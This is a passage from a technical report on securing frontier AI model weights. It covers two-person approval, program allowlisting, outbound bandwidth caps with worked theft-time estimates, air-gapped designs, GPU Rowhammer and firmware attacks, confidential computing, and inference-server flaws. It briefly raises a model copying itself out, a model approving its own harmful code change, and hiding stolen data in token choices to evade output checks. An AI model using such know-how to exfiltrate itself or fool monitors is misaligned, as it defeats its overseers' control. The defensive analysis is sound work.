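Short-lived credentials are effective against phishing, stolen laptops and former employees, but do little about a current employee who is entitled to access. Researchers have to log in more often, and long training runs need automatic renewal that works every time, since a failed renewal could stop thousands of accelerators.

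### Requiring two people

Two-person authorisation addresses the risk from employees who have legitimate access. Under the system Anthropic described in 2025, anyone who needs access to the weights authenticates with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person must approve the request at that time. The permission then expires automatically.

The rule also has to cover changes to the software around the weights, or an attacker could rewrite the code that enforces it. RAND requires two approvals for such changes at SL3 and warns against bypasses, such as a command that forces a change through or a way to read the files without the official tool. At SL4 it adds a delay of about 24 hours between proposal and approval. Without the delay, someone who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it overnight. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart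 and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic secret between two people so that neither can act alone. At least one of them must come from the most heavily vetted group of staff.

If a second employee must approve each request for access to the weights, a bribed administrator or a single stolen account is no longer enough to take them. Two colluding employees can still do it, and so can one employee whose colleague approves requests out of habit. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder.

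Anthropic does not promise that its two-person system will stop the people who use it from stealing weights, though the system makes theft harder for them. Anthropic's 2025 standard covers "basic" insiders, defined as people without even temporary access to systems that process weights. It excludes anyone who has such access or can request it, and those are the people who use the two-person system.

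Researchers lose time waiting for approvals, and someone has to be available at night to give them. Anthropic reduces this burden by having Claude help review routine code changes, mostly in less sensitive files. This is reasonable for minor edits, but a model that wrote an important change shouldn't also give the second approval, because whatever led it to write something harmful could also lead it to approve it.

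### Running only approved programs near the weights

*Allowlisting* means that a machine runs only programs on an approved list, checking each program's digital signature or fingerprint before starting it. Anthropic introduced allowlisting on employees' devices as part of ASL-3 and said that allowlisting and its monitoring software together block less sophisticated malware. Anthropic also requires signed code changes in the repositories that hold weights and security software.

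RAND reserves strict allowlisting for SL4, where every program needs a thorough security review unless an important business reason justifies an exception. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail that review because they depend on so many other packages. A developer would have to put great effort into securing them or build its own.

An approved program can still leak the weights through the results it returns. RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a given position. One call reveals almost nothing, but a program that calls it for every position extracts the whole model. A tool that lets a researcher train the model against any formula and reports the result has the same weakness. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a program would reveal over billions of calls.

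RAND's SL3 offers three ways to work under these restrictions. Most people can use narrow functions that the security team has checked, such as sending text in and getting text out. Researchers who need to run their own code can use a server with strictly limited output. Work that needs the most freedom with the weights, including some research on a model's internals, can be done on an isolated network in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. Such a room is expensive and hard to provide for many people.

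Allowlisting stops common malware and makes it harder for an intruder to install tools for copying files, but an attacker with a zero-day in an approved program can get around it. It probably slows researchers down more than any of the earlier steps, because they can no longer try a new library in an afternoon.

### Capping outbound traffic

A cap on outbound traffic still works when the other steps have failed. A thief with the right credentials, two approvals and a signed program would still need to move a very large file through a capped connection. The cap applies equally to criminals, foreign intelligence services and a model trying to copy itself out. It does not stop someone from walking out with a drive, which is one reason to encrypt the weights first.

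In May 2025, Anthropic introduced "preliminary" caps on the flow of data out of its systems. It described them as more specific to protecting weights than its other controls, many of which are common elsewhere. It expected to lower the caps over time until it became very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. Setting the caps also had the immediate benefit of requiring Anthropic to find out where its data was going.

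RAND gives example limits as a share of the model's size. At SL3, researchers who run their own code on the weights could take out data equal to less than 1% of that size a year. At SL4, about 5% a year could leave through all connections combined. Hardware enforces the SL4 limit, for example through a cable that can't carry more, so an intruder who takes over the software cannot raise it.

These limits have to apply to everyone's combined output. RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each have 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. If all 50 used their full quotas, the total would be 600 GB a year, or 60% of the weights of a 1 terabyte (TB) model. RAND's SL5 limit of 50 GB a month for an isolated network also allows 600 GB a year, though several people have to approve anything that leaves. A limit in gigabytes needs recalculating for each model.

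A cap constrains researchers when they want to move checkpoints between sites or download large records of a model's internal activity. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether caps are worthwhile. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Each side can be right about a different kind of site, as a worked example shows.

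### A worked example with one terabyte

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, so the weights take up 1 TB, or 8 trillion bits. Assume also that the thief fully controls the sending machine, uses all the available capacity without interruption, loses none of it to overhead, and goes unnoticed.

A fast data-centre link, carrying 100 gigabits a second, can transfer a terabyte of weights in 80 seconds. Capping the rate at 10 megabits a second would make the same transfer take 9.3 days.

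Now suppose the site serves customers and its machines together produce 1 million tokens a second. At 4 bytes each, that is 4 megabytes a second. If the thief used all of this output to carry the weights, the theft would take 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days. With only 1% of the output, it would take 289 days.

The thief can also shrink the model first. Models often work reasonably well at 4 bits per weight, so RAND advises developers to assume the thief has a 4-bit copy when they set limits. Many models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which are active at a time, and a quarter of the weights might be enough for a dangerous model. RAND therefore recommends treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is.

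| Route out | 1 TB (full copy) | 500 GB (4 bits per weight) | 100 GB (tenfold margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s link | 80 seconds | 40 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s cap | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 22 hours |
| All output of the serving fleet | 2.9 days | 1.4 days | 6.9 hours |
| 1% of the fleet's output | 289 days | 145 days | 29 days |
| Cap of 50 GB a year (5% of 1 TB) | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

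The 10-megabit cap makes the theft 10,000 times slower, but it only helps if someone notices and responds within days, or within hours if the thief has compressed the model well. The cap of 50 GB a year is about 13 kilobits a second. At that rate, a full copy would take far longer than a model usually stays valuable, so the cap would help even if nobody detected the theft.

The margin for compression is the least certain number in the table. A developer can estimate it by compressing its own model step by step and repeating the capability tests at each step. The cap has to be low enough to keep the smallest version that still crosses the threshold from leaving. Compression methods improve, so the developer should repeat the tests over time and leave some room for error.

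### Why a serving site needs more than a cap

A training or research site can work with a tight cap on outgoing data, because results, charts and summaries are tiny compared with the weights. A busy serving site sends out too much text for that. The fleet in the example sends out 126 TB of legitimate text a year, 126 times the size of the model, and a cap of 50 GB a year would cut its output from a million tokens a second to about 400. Any cap high enough to serve its customers would also allow the weights to be sent out in under three days.

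Dividing the fleet helps against a limited break-in. RAND allows the protected area to be as small as a single device. If 1,000 servers shared the output equally and each had its own cap, a thief who controlled one server would need almost eight years to extract the weights, though controlling all of them would still cut that to 2.9 days.

Rate limits on customer accounts help in a similar way. At RAND's suggested limit of 100 tokens a second, one account would take 79 years to receive 1 TB, but 1,000 accounts working together would take 29 days. Protecting the weights therefore includes finding groups of accounts that belong to the same person.

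The remaining option is to check that outgoing text really is the model's answer. The time a theft takes is

T = S ÷ (R × f),

where S is the size of the smallest useful copy, R is the rate at which the site sends data, and f is the fraction of that data the thief can use without detection. A serving site can't reduce R very much, so it has to reduce f.

In the example, f = 1% could mean that one answer in every hundred is a piece of the encrypted weights. Monitoring for unreadable output, which RAND recommends at SL3, should catch that. But f = 1% could also mean that the thief hides about a third of a bit in every token by steering the choice between equally natural words. The text would look normal, and the only way to detect the hidden data would be to compare the text with what the model would otherwise have produced.

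Anthropic has built a prototype that might help by checking whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the prototype runs on live production traffic. Anthropic also began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has already caught one rare, harmless error. The company wants to make sure nobody has tampered with the outputs, but the same check should also expose an answer that a thief had replaced with stolen data. Data hidden in subtle changes in word choice is harder to detect, because models normally pick words with some randomness. The roadmap gives no figure for how much hidden data could get past the prototype.

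If such checks could reduce f to 0.01%, stealing the full terabyte would take 79 years, and even the 100 GB version would take almost eight. A cap alone can protect sites where little data needs to leave, once the developer has allowed for compression. A large serving site also depends on output checks, and there is still little evidence that these work well enough.

### The SL5 draft's design

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies most of these steps in their strictest form. Its outer layer is an *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. Developers would build, train and internally use their most sensitive models on it. The network can cover several data centres and offices, so researchers could work from a city, away from the machines.

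Traffic between those sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers. If one device has a flaw or a backdoor, the other still protects the data. This is the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". The rooms on the network follow the construction standards for US classified facilities, with shielding against stray radio signals and no wireless devices. Nobody may be inside alone.

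The machines that handle the weights sit in *weight enclaves* inside this air-gapped network. The enclaves contain as little software as possible, and all of it must pass testing and be signed before it runs. Nobody can write and run code interactively there. Researchers and AI agents can try out new code more freely elsewhere on the network, but agents' experiments run in confined environments.

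The physical bandwidth limit on each enclave is meant to prevent theft even if every other control fails and nobody notices. To leave enough bandwidth for useful work, developers can process results inside the enclave and send out only what others need. For example, they can remove the model's long reasoning text from its answers, or have the model write a plan that a weaker model outside the enclave carries out.

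This relies on the weights being much larger than the output that has to leave, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that other controls are necessary where that isn't true. They designed the network mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research, whose best model would be more valuable for internal research than as a public product. Even then, thousands of automated researchers could produce a great deal of text and code, so the developer would have to compare its own expected output with the size of its weights.

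The design cannot support a public chatbot because no part of the network is open to outsiders. A company could sell access to weaker models from ordinary sites, or run finished models at separate SL5 sites of the kind RAND now considers feasible.

### Cost and feasibility

The Task Force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, and aims to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. Many of the doubts about this goal have more to do with people than with machines. Thiergart said in 2025 that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that government-style compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much. She also thought it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to remote data centres.

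The 2026 draft answers some of this by allowing city offices on the protected network and replacing government clearances with a private vetting system of five tiers. But Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that private vetting can stop a state from placing or recruiting a spy. They also leave open whether having a company's own security chief certify its facilities, as the draft proposes, would provide meaningful assurance.

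Several technical questions are also unresolved. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even two encryption devices can protect a long-distance link from the most capable states. They give no figure for the bandwidth limit, although in the worked example a cap of 10 megabits a second protects the weights for days and a cap of 13 kilobits a second protects them for years. Suitable accelerators may not arrive in time either.

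There is less dispute that current practice needs to be stronger. In its August 2026 risk report, as summarised by rud.is, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could reliably stop states that use new chains of zero-days. It expected defence to get harder as developers spread their models across more computing providers with uneven security, and theft to become more attractive as companies close off easier ways of misusing or imitating their models.

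Anthropic has changed its view of isolated networks as it has worked on them. In May 2026, it doubted they would be feasible within one or two years, when it thinks very powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototype environments, run its main kinds of work in them to measure the loss of productivity, and begun putting the necessary controls into its real systems. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

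This is the best available sign that developers can work behind an air gap, but the prototypes did not include matching physical security. Anthropic's roadmap also omits the productivity loss the company measured, which other developers would need to judge whether SL5 would slow their research by a few per cent or by half.

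## Securing the hardware and encrypting data in use

Access rules, lists of approved programs and traffic caps are only as reliable as the machines that enforce them. An attacker who controls the software beneath the operating system can switch these controls off, and the system's own logs may contain no record of it. Hardening a machine therefore starts with its *firmware*, the software stored on its components.

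A server in an AI cluster contains several small computers besides its main processor. The server's boot firmware, usually called UEFI, starts the hardware and loads the operating system. The management controller, network cards, storage controllers and accelerators all run their own firmware. Guo and Tomlinson rank tampering with this code among the most significant threats to an AI data centre.

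### Why malicious firmware survives reinstallation

Reinstalling an operating system rewrites the disk, but boot firmware is stored in a separate memory chip on the motherboard. Malicious code in that chip remains after a reinstall, or even a disk replacement, and runs before the operating system does.

An attacker can get that far through a flaw in the management controller. Researchers have found controllers that leaked credentials, exposed insecure remote interfaces, or gave an intruder a route into the host. An attacker can also rent the machine. Some cloud companies offer "bare metal" servers, on which the customer controls everything above the hardware and may be able to leave malicious code behind for the next customer.

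The main defence is *secure boot*, which depends on a *hardware root of trust*, a component whose code and keys an attacker cannot rewrite. When the machine starts, the root of trust checks the digital signature on the boot firmware. The firmware then checks the bootloader, and the bootloader checks the operating system kernel. If a signature is wrong, the machine stops or restores a known good copy. Many machines also record a fingerprint of each stage in a security chip, so that another computer can later confirm what ran.

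Secure boot has gaps. It accepts old firmware that has a known flaw if its signature is valid, unless the operator has blocked that version. It also doesn't automatically cover the management controller, network cards and accelerators, which need their own checks. The check itself can also be faulty. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure method to verify updates to their internal code (microcode), so an attacker could load malicious updates.

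### The order of work

Operators should secure the management network first, because someone who controls it can undo the other protections. Management controllers should sit on a network that customers' jobs, office computers and AI agents cannot reach. Administrators should enter it through one monitored gateway that requires a second authentication factor. Each controller needs its own password and current firmware, and the operator should turn off unused remote interfaces.

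Next, the operator should verify the firmware against a list of every component that runs it, with the approved version and fingerprint for each. The operator should check each machine when it arrives, after repairs, and whenever a bare-metal customer returns it. A machine that fails should stay out of service until someone has rewritten its firmware from a trusted copy, using equipment that doesn't depend on the suspect code.

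The third task is to clear accelerator memory between users, after a crash as well as a normal exit. An operator can test this by filling the memory with a known pattern, killing the job, and searching for the pattern from a second account.

Finally, the operator should enable *error-correcting code* (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can repair a single wrong bit and detect two. ECC was originally meant to protect against accidental errors, but attackers can now cause errors deliberately. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* explains that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC built into the memory chips turn it on automatically. On older cards, the operator has to check that it is on.

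### Flipping bits in accelerator memory

Memory chips store bits as electrical charges arranged in rows. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program accesses some rows so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring rows, which may hold another user's data. Researchers have known about this problem in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory and ECC turned off. They attacked four sections of the memory and flipped eight bits in total. In five image-recognition models, a single flip cut accuracy from 57–80% to 0.12% or less.

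One bit can do this because of how computers store numbers. A 16-bit weight has one bit for its sign, five for an exponent and ten for the digits. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 raises the exponent by 16, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the calculations that use it. Two of the four flips the researchers tried changed this bit. The other two changed minor digits and shifted accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

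The attack required the attacker and victim to take turns on one card, and the victim to use memory-management software that immediately reuses freed memory. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100, a data-centre accelerator with a different type of memory. ECC would have corrected all eight flips on the A6000, but would have made machine-learning programs run 3% to 10% slower. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA recommended enabling ECC and said the risk varied with the memory chip, the product and its settings.

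In 2026, researchers moved from damaging models to taking over the host computer. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, and says GeForge gave an ordinary user full control of the host. Tom's Hardware reported that most of the 25 GDDR6 cards tested were vulnerable. One remedy was to turn on the *IOMMU*, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. But BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes an attack that works even with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that the graphics driver trusts.

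Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then showed in *GPUThor* that ECC can also fail. They tested four NVIDIA workstation cards and, with ECC off, caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer. With that many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same small block of data, which is more than ECC can repair. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one disabled the card until a reset. The researchers also took control of the host after about four days of preparation.

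ECC and the IOMMU are still worth using together. On that A6000, the researchers found 26 usable double errors and one usable triple error. They took over the host with double errors only when the IOMMU was off, but the triple error worked even when it was on. An attacker facing both defences therefore had one usable error instead of 27. Administrators can also watch for a jump in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

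NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, and the researchers scheduled their attack code for release on 15 November. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, warned its members that a driver update doesn't fully fix the problem. It advised them to list their cards and memory types and start with shared GDDR6 systems.

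The largest training clusters use accelerators with high-bandwidth memory, and Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the cards of this type that they tested. The risk is greater on the cheaper workstation cards that companies may use for small models and experiments. GPUThor requires only permission to run programs on the card, which a developer may also give to an AI agent. If an agent scores highly on hacking evaluations, its GPU work should run on hardware that has resisted these attacks, in a machine that holds nothing else of value.

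### How confidential computing works on a GPU

Confidential computing is meant to keep weights hidden from the machine's operator, and from an intruder who has taken over the operator's software, even while a server is using them. On current NVIDIA systems it works in four steps:

1. **Start a protected virtual machine.** The main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system never has. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.
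2. **Connect the GPU.** The GPU starts in confidential mode and sets up an encrypted session with the virtual machine. Data then travels between them in encrypted form. On recent multi-GPU systems, the links between the GPUs are encrypted too.
3. **Check the attestation reports.** The processor signs a report of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, and the GPU signs one about itself. The owner of the weights checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers, that the reports are fresh, and that the software matches an approved list.
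4. **Release the key.** Only then does the owner's key server send the decryption key, over a connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU.

The check must come before the key is released, because otherwise any machine that requested the key could get it. The approved list also needs protection. Anyone who can add an entry can get the key released to software that copies the weights out.

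The operator still controls the machine's power, network and disks, so it can shut down the service, slow it, or refuse to start it. It can also see when requests arrive, how much data passes in and out, and how long each answer takes. The protected software has to encrypt everything it stores or sends, because the hardware protects only data in use. It should also check that its stored data is current, since the operator could put back an earlier encrypted disk.

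Encrypted memory can also leak information. If the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, someone watching the memory can tell when a value repeats. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that used such patterns to extract model weights. To reduce such leaks, NVIDIA disables precise timers and GPU profiling in confidential mode, which also makes it harder for the owner to diagnose problems.

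Attestation confirms which software started, but that software may still have flaws. If an attacker exploits an approved inference server through a malicious request, the attack happens inside the protected area, where the weights are readable.

### What it costs in speed

The measured slowdowns range from almost nothing to about 40%. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, served several language models from one H100, swapping them in and out of its memory. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, kept a single model loaded. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a wider set of tests on the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in reporting small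 slowdowns.

| Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
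| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software, ten request sizes | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 2,048-token answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | About 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | The same training in 8-bit | About 19% | Asad and Grunseid |

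These losses are percentages of normal throughput. Wang and colleagues divide by the lower throughput with confidential computing, so they report larger gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%.

Much of the variation comes from software. On a B200, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds each time the main processor sends the GPU a piece of work. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the serving software sent about 185 pieces per step of text generation. The expected delay is therefore about 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the measured 2.28. Bundling the pieces removes most of this delay. Asad and Grunseid also changed the software so that the GPU no longer waits while each new token is copied back.

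Encrypting traffic between GPUs takes 10% to 18% of the links' bandwidth, which explains why training slows down more than serving long answers does. This overhead is harder to avoid than others, which larger batches can make smaller relative to the total work. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown on an H200 was large for short inputs and small batches and shrank as both grew.

Loading a model is slow in confidential mode because all its weights have to cross the encrypted connection. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes a second, against 51.6 normally. At those speeds, a 140-gigabyte model takes 40 seconds to load instead of less than three. The delay occurs only once for a company that keeps one model in memory, but it adds up for one that constantly swaps models.

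Operators also need spare capacity for busy periods. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the larger model stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 without it. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity on similar machines.

None of these tests covers training across many servers. On the B200 system, confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory, so data has to pass through the main processors. A new standard for connecting devices securely may eventually allow direct transfers. Until then, the 12% loss on one server is a poor guide to the slowdown in a frontier training run. The speed tests also did not check whether the protection worked, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs with secure boot turned off.

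### Physical attacks on protected memory

In October 2025, Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access could defeat the protection. The attack uses a device placed between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory to record the traffic, and relies on spotting repeated values in the encrypted memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports.

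A stolen signing key is worse than a glimpse of one machine's memory because an attacker can use it to forge an attestation report for a machine that has no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged Intel report that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level. The researchers also used extracted keys to get around NVIDIA's GPU attestation and run AI workloads unprotected. A key server that accepted such a report would send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights.

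Intel and AMD both said their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel did not assign a CVE and cannot fix the memory encryption by updating the processor's internal code. AMD planned no firmware update, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations.

The manufacturers' position is consistent but leaves a problem for customers, who often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust whoever has the machine. RAND's least capable class of attacker could afford the equipment, but the attack takes more skill than that class has, and time alone with a server. Owners of weights can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from registered machines in buildings with good physical security. They should also give each site its own keys, so that one compromised server doesn't expose every model.

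### When it is worth the cost

The case for confidential computing is clearest on rented machines. The developer still has to trust the provider's physical security, but no longer has to trust every administrator or piece of host software. When well-configured software is serving long answers, the performance loss is about 3%, which is small for that protection.

Confidential computing also suits organisations that need to work together without trusting one another. For example, a hospital may want to run a company's private model on patient records without showing the company the records or receiving the model's weights. Both can inspect the attestation report before releasing their keys. They still have to agree on the software and check what it sends out, because an approved program could leak either side's data.

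The case for confidential computing is weaker in a developer's own data centre, where the owner of the weights also runs the machines. It can still stop a rogue administrator or an intruder on the host, so it makes sense as an extra layer of protection for serving models. When training runs across many servers, the blocked network transfers could slow training far more than the published tests suggest, and the developer may get more from separating the management network and restricting physical access.

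Deployment at a customer's site is the hardest case. Confidential computing would prevent the customer's administrators from copying the weights without a physical attack, but they have the machine and as much time as they like. Locked cabinets and tamper alarms make an attack riskier without ruling it out. The developer should therefore decide what to send based on what would happen if the customer extracted the weights. If capability tests show that theft of the model would be dangerous, the developer should keep it in buildings it controls and give the customer a weaker one.

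## Hardening inference servers and cluster software

Confidential computing shuts out a machine's operator, but not an attacker who breaks into the software running inside the protected area. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes such an attack on the company, which runs open models in protected hardware. On 8 November 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source inference server, and ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker could have read requests as that server processed them, including requests sent in confidential mode.

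The attacker then moved on to other systems, where they downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older deployment outside the protected hardware. The logs exposed two customers' access keys. NEAR AI fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported it to the SGLang project. But The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) noted that the company had named neither a CVE nor the affected versions, so other SGLang users could not check whether they had the same flaw.

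Operators therefore have to make the serving software harder to break into and ensure that an intruder who does break in can reach little else.

### From a user's request to the accelerator

The gateway checks the customer's key and passes the request to an inference server, whose front end splits the text into tokens and decodes any images or video. A scheduler inside the server groups requests from many users into batches to keep the accelerators busy. Worker processes, often one per accelerator, hold the weights and do the calculations. If the model is too large for one accelerator, the workers constantly exchange data.

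Cluster software such as Kubernetes, Slurm or Ray assigns each process to a machine. A container runtime starts the process there, and on NVIDIA hardware an add-on called the Container Toolkit gives it access to the GPU.

| Component | Input it may accept with too little checking | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Details about where a request came from | Another customer's rights, or an administrator's |
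| Server front end | Images, video, links and unusual request options | Control of the server, or a crash |
| Workers | Data from anything that can reach their ports | Code running next to the weights |
| Cluster software | Jobs from anyone on the same network | Code running on every machine |
| Container runtime | Settings inside a container image | Control of the host |

Much of this software began as research code for a small group of colleagues on a private network, where these shortcuts did little harm. The shortcuts became dangerous when companies ran the same code on shared clusters and on servers exposed to the internet.

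### Control panels without a login

Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python jobs across a cluster, for years did not check who submitted a job. Ray's security guide warns that anyone who can reach its dashboard or job service can run any code on the cluster. The maintainers considered the missing check a design choice because they intended Ray only for tightly controlled networks. They disputed the resulting vulnerability report, CVE-2023-48022, and never patched the issue directly.

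Because of the dispute, most scanning tools did not report the problem. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* describes the first known wave of attacks, which the company named ShadowRay. Lumelsky and Elbaz's *ShadowRay 2.0* (November 2025) describes a second wave by different attackers. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand, though attackers had compromised only some of them and others were decoys.

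The attackers mostly mined cryptocurrency. They used Ray's scheduler to spread to every machine in a cluster and kept processor use to about 60% to avoid attention. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while a hidden program occupied 23.9 GB of their memory. The same access would have let the attackers copy models and data.

Ray added a login token in version 2.52.0. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) presented the token as a missing layer of Ray's security, but it was off by default. The research company VulnCheck rated this default setting 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. According to Ray's documentation, the token is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. Everyone who uses a cluster shares one token, which travels unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. The token never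 expires, so a leaked one works until someone replaces it.

A private network doesn't fully protect a control panel that has no login, because a malicious web page can reach the panel through the browser of an employee on that network. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let such a page reach a developer's Ray dashboard and run code. Ray versions before 2.52.0 relied on a browser check that attackers could get around. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*).

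The same technique works against other local software. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, has no login and accepts only local connections unless the user changes a setting. Many users change it. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 Ollama machines reachable from the internet. Attackers may still reach a correctly configured copy through other software. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes how researchers used a browser attack on NVIDIA's NemoClaw to reach Ollama and make a lasting change to a model's behaviour.

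Adding a proxy with a login can also expose a server. Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) describes a flaw in GPUStack, a program for managing GPU clusters, that gave anyone administrator access if a proxy ran on the same machine. Attackers have exploited the flaw. Version 2.2.2 fixes it, but operators also have to revoke any keys the attackers created and replace cloud credentials, because both still work after an upgrade. After setting up a proxy, an operator should check from outside that no one can get in without a password.

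### Unsafe data between workers

Workers need to send each other Python objects, such as a batch of requests. Python's built-in format for this, *pickle*, can include instructions that run as soon as the receiving program loads the object. A worker that accepts pickled data from the network therefore lets the sender run code on it, and checking the object after loading is too late because the code has already run.

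In November 2025, Oligo Security traced one such mistake, which it called ShadowMQ, through several inference servers. Meta had fixed it in Llama Stack in 2024, but similar code was also in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and others, partly because developers had copied files from one project to another. Meta's fix did not protect the other servers, and an operator who followed only Meta's announcements would not have known that they had the same weakness.

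Developers have continued to make this mistake. In September 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) listed a critical flaw of this type in the inference server LightLLM. Another was reported a month later in LMCache, which stores models' intermediate results so that servers can reuse them. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) said that the attack worked if the operator had made LMCache's multi-process server reachable from other machines, and that no fix existed. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.3.9 up to, but not including, 0.5.6. Operators should keep the service off the network until they confirm with the project that 0.5.6 contains a fix.

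A safer format doesn't prevent every attack. llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on ordinary computers, has an optional component for dividing a model among several machines. In November 2026, VulnCheck disclosed that the component skipped a size check on certain messages, so an attacker without a login could overwrite memory and possibly run code. Faisal (2026) reported in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the fix had come out two days earlier.

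Developers should use formats that can hold only data, and check the size and type of everything that arrives. Operators usually can't change the format, but they can make sure only the intended workers can connect.

### Media and other complicated input

A firewall can block outsiders from connecting to the workers, but the server still has to accept requests from users. If a model accepts images and video, the server also needs large decoding libraries, which process files that an attacker may have made.

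A flaw in vLLM, CVE-2026-22778, combined two weaknesses. Computers normally place a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses so that an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which address to target. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message that included one of these addresses. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-22778*, this leak cut the number of possible locations from 4 billion to about eight. The second weakness, in a video decoder, let the attacker overwrite memory and take over the server.

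Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rated the flaw critical because the attacker needed neither a login nor any action by a user. vLLM requires no login by default, and according to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the attack remains possible even with an access key enabled. Orca Security had seen no confirmed attacks when it described the flaw. Operators can reduce the risk from similar flaws by turning off media types they don't need, returning only generic error messages, and decoding media in a separate process that cannot read the model weights.

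Text can also be dangerous if the server treats part of it as code. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) lists a critical flaw in SGLang versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 that let remote attackers run Python code this way. The listing appeared three weeks before the NEAR AI breach, but nothing published connects the two.

### NVIDIA's Triton server and Container Toolkit

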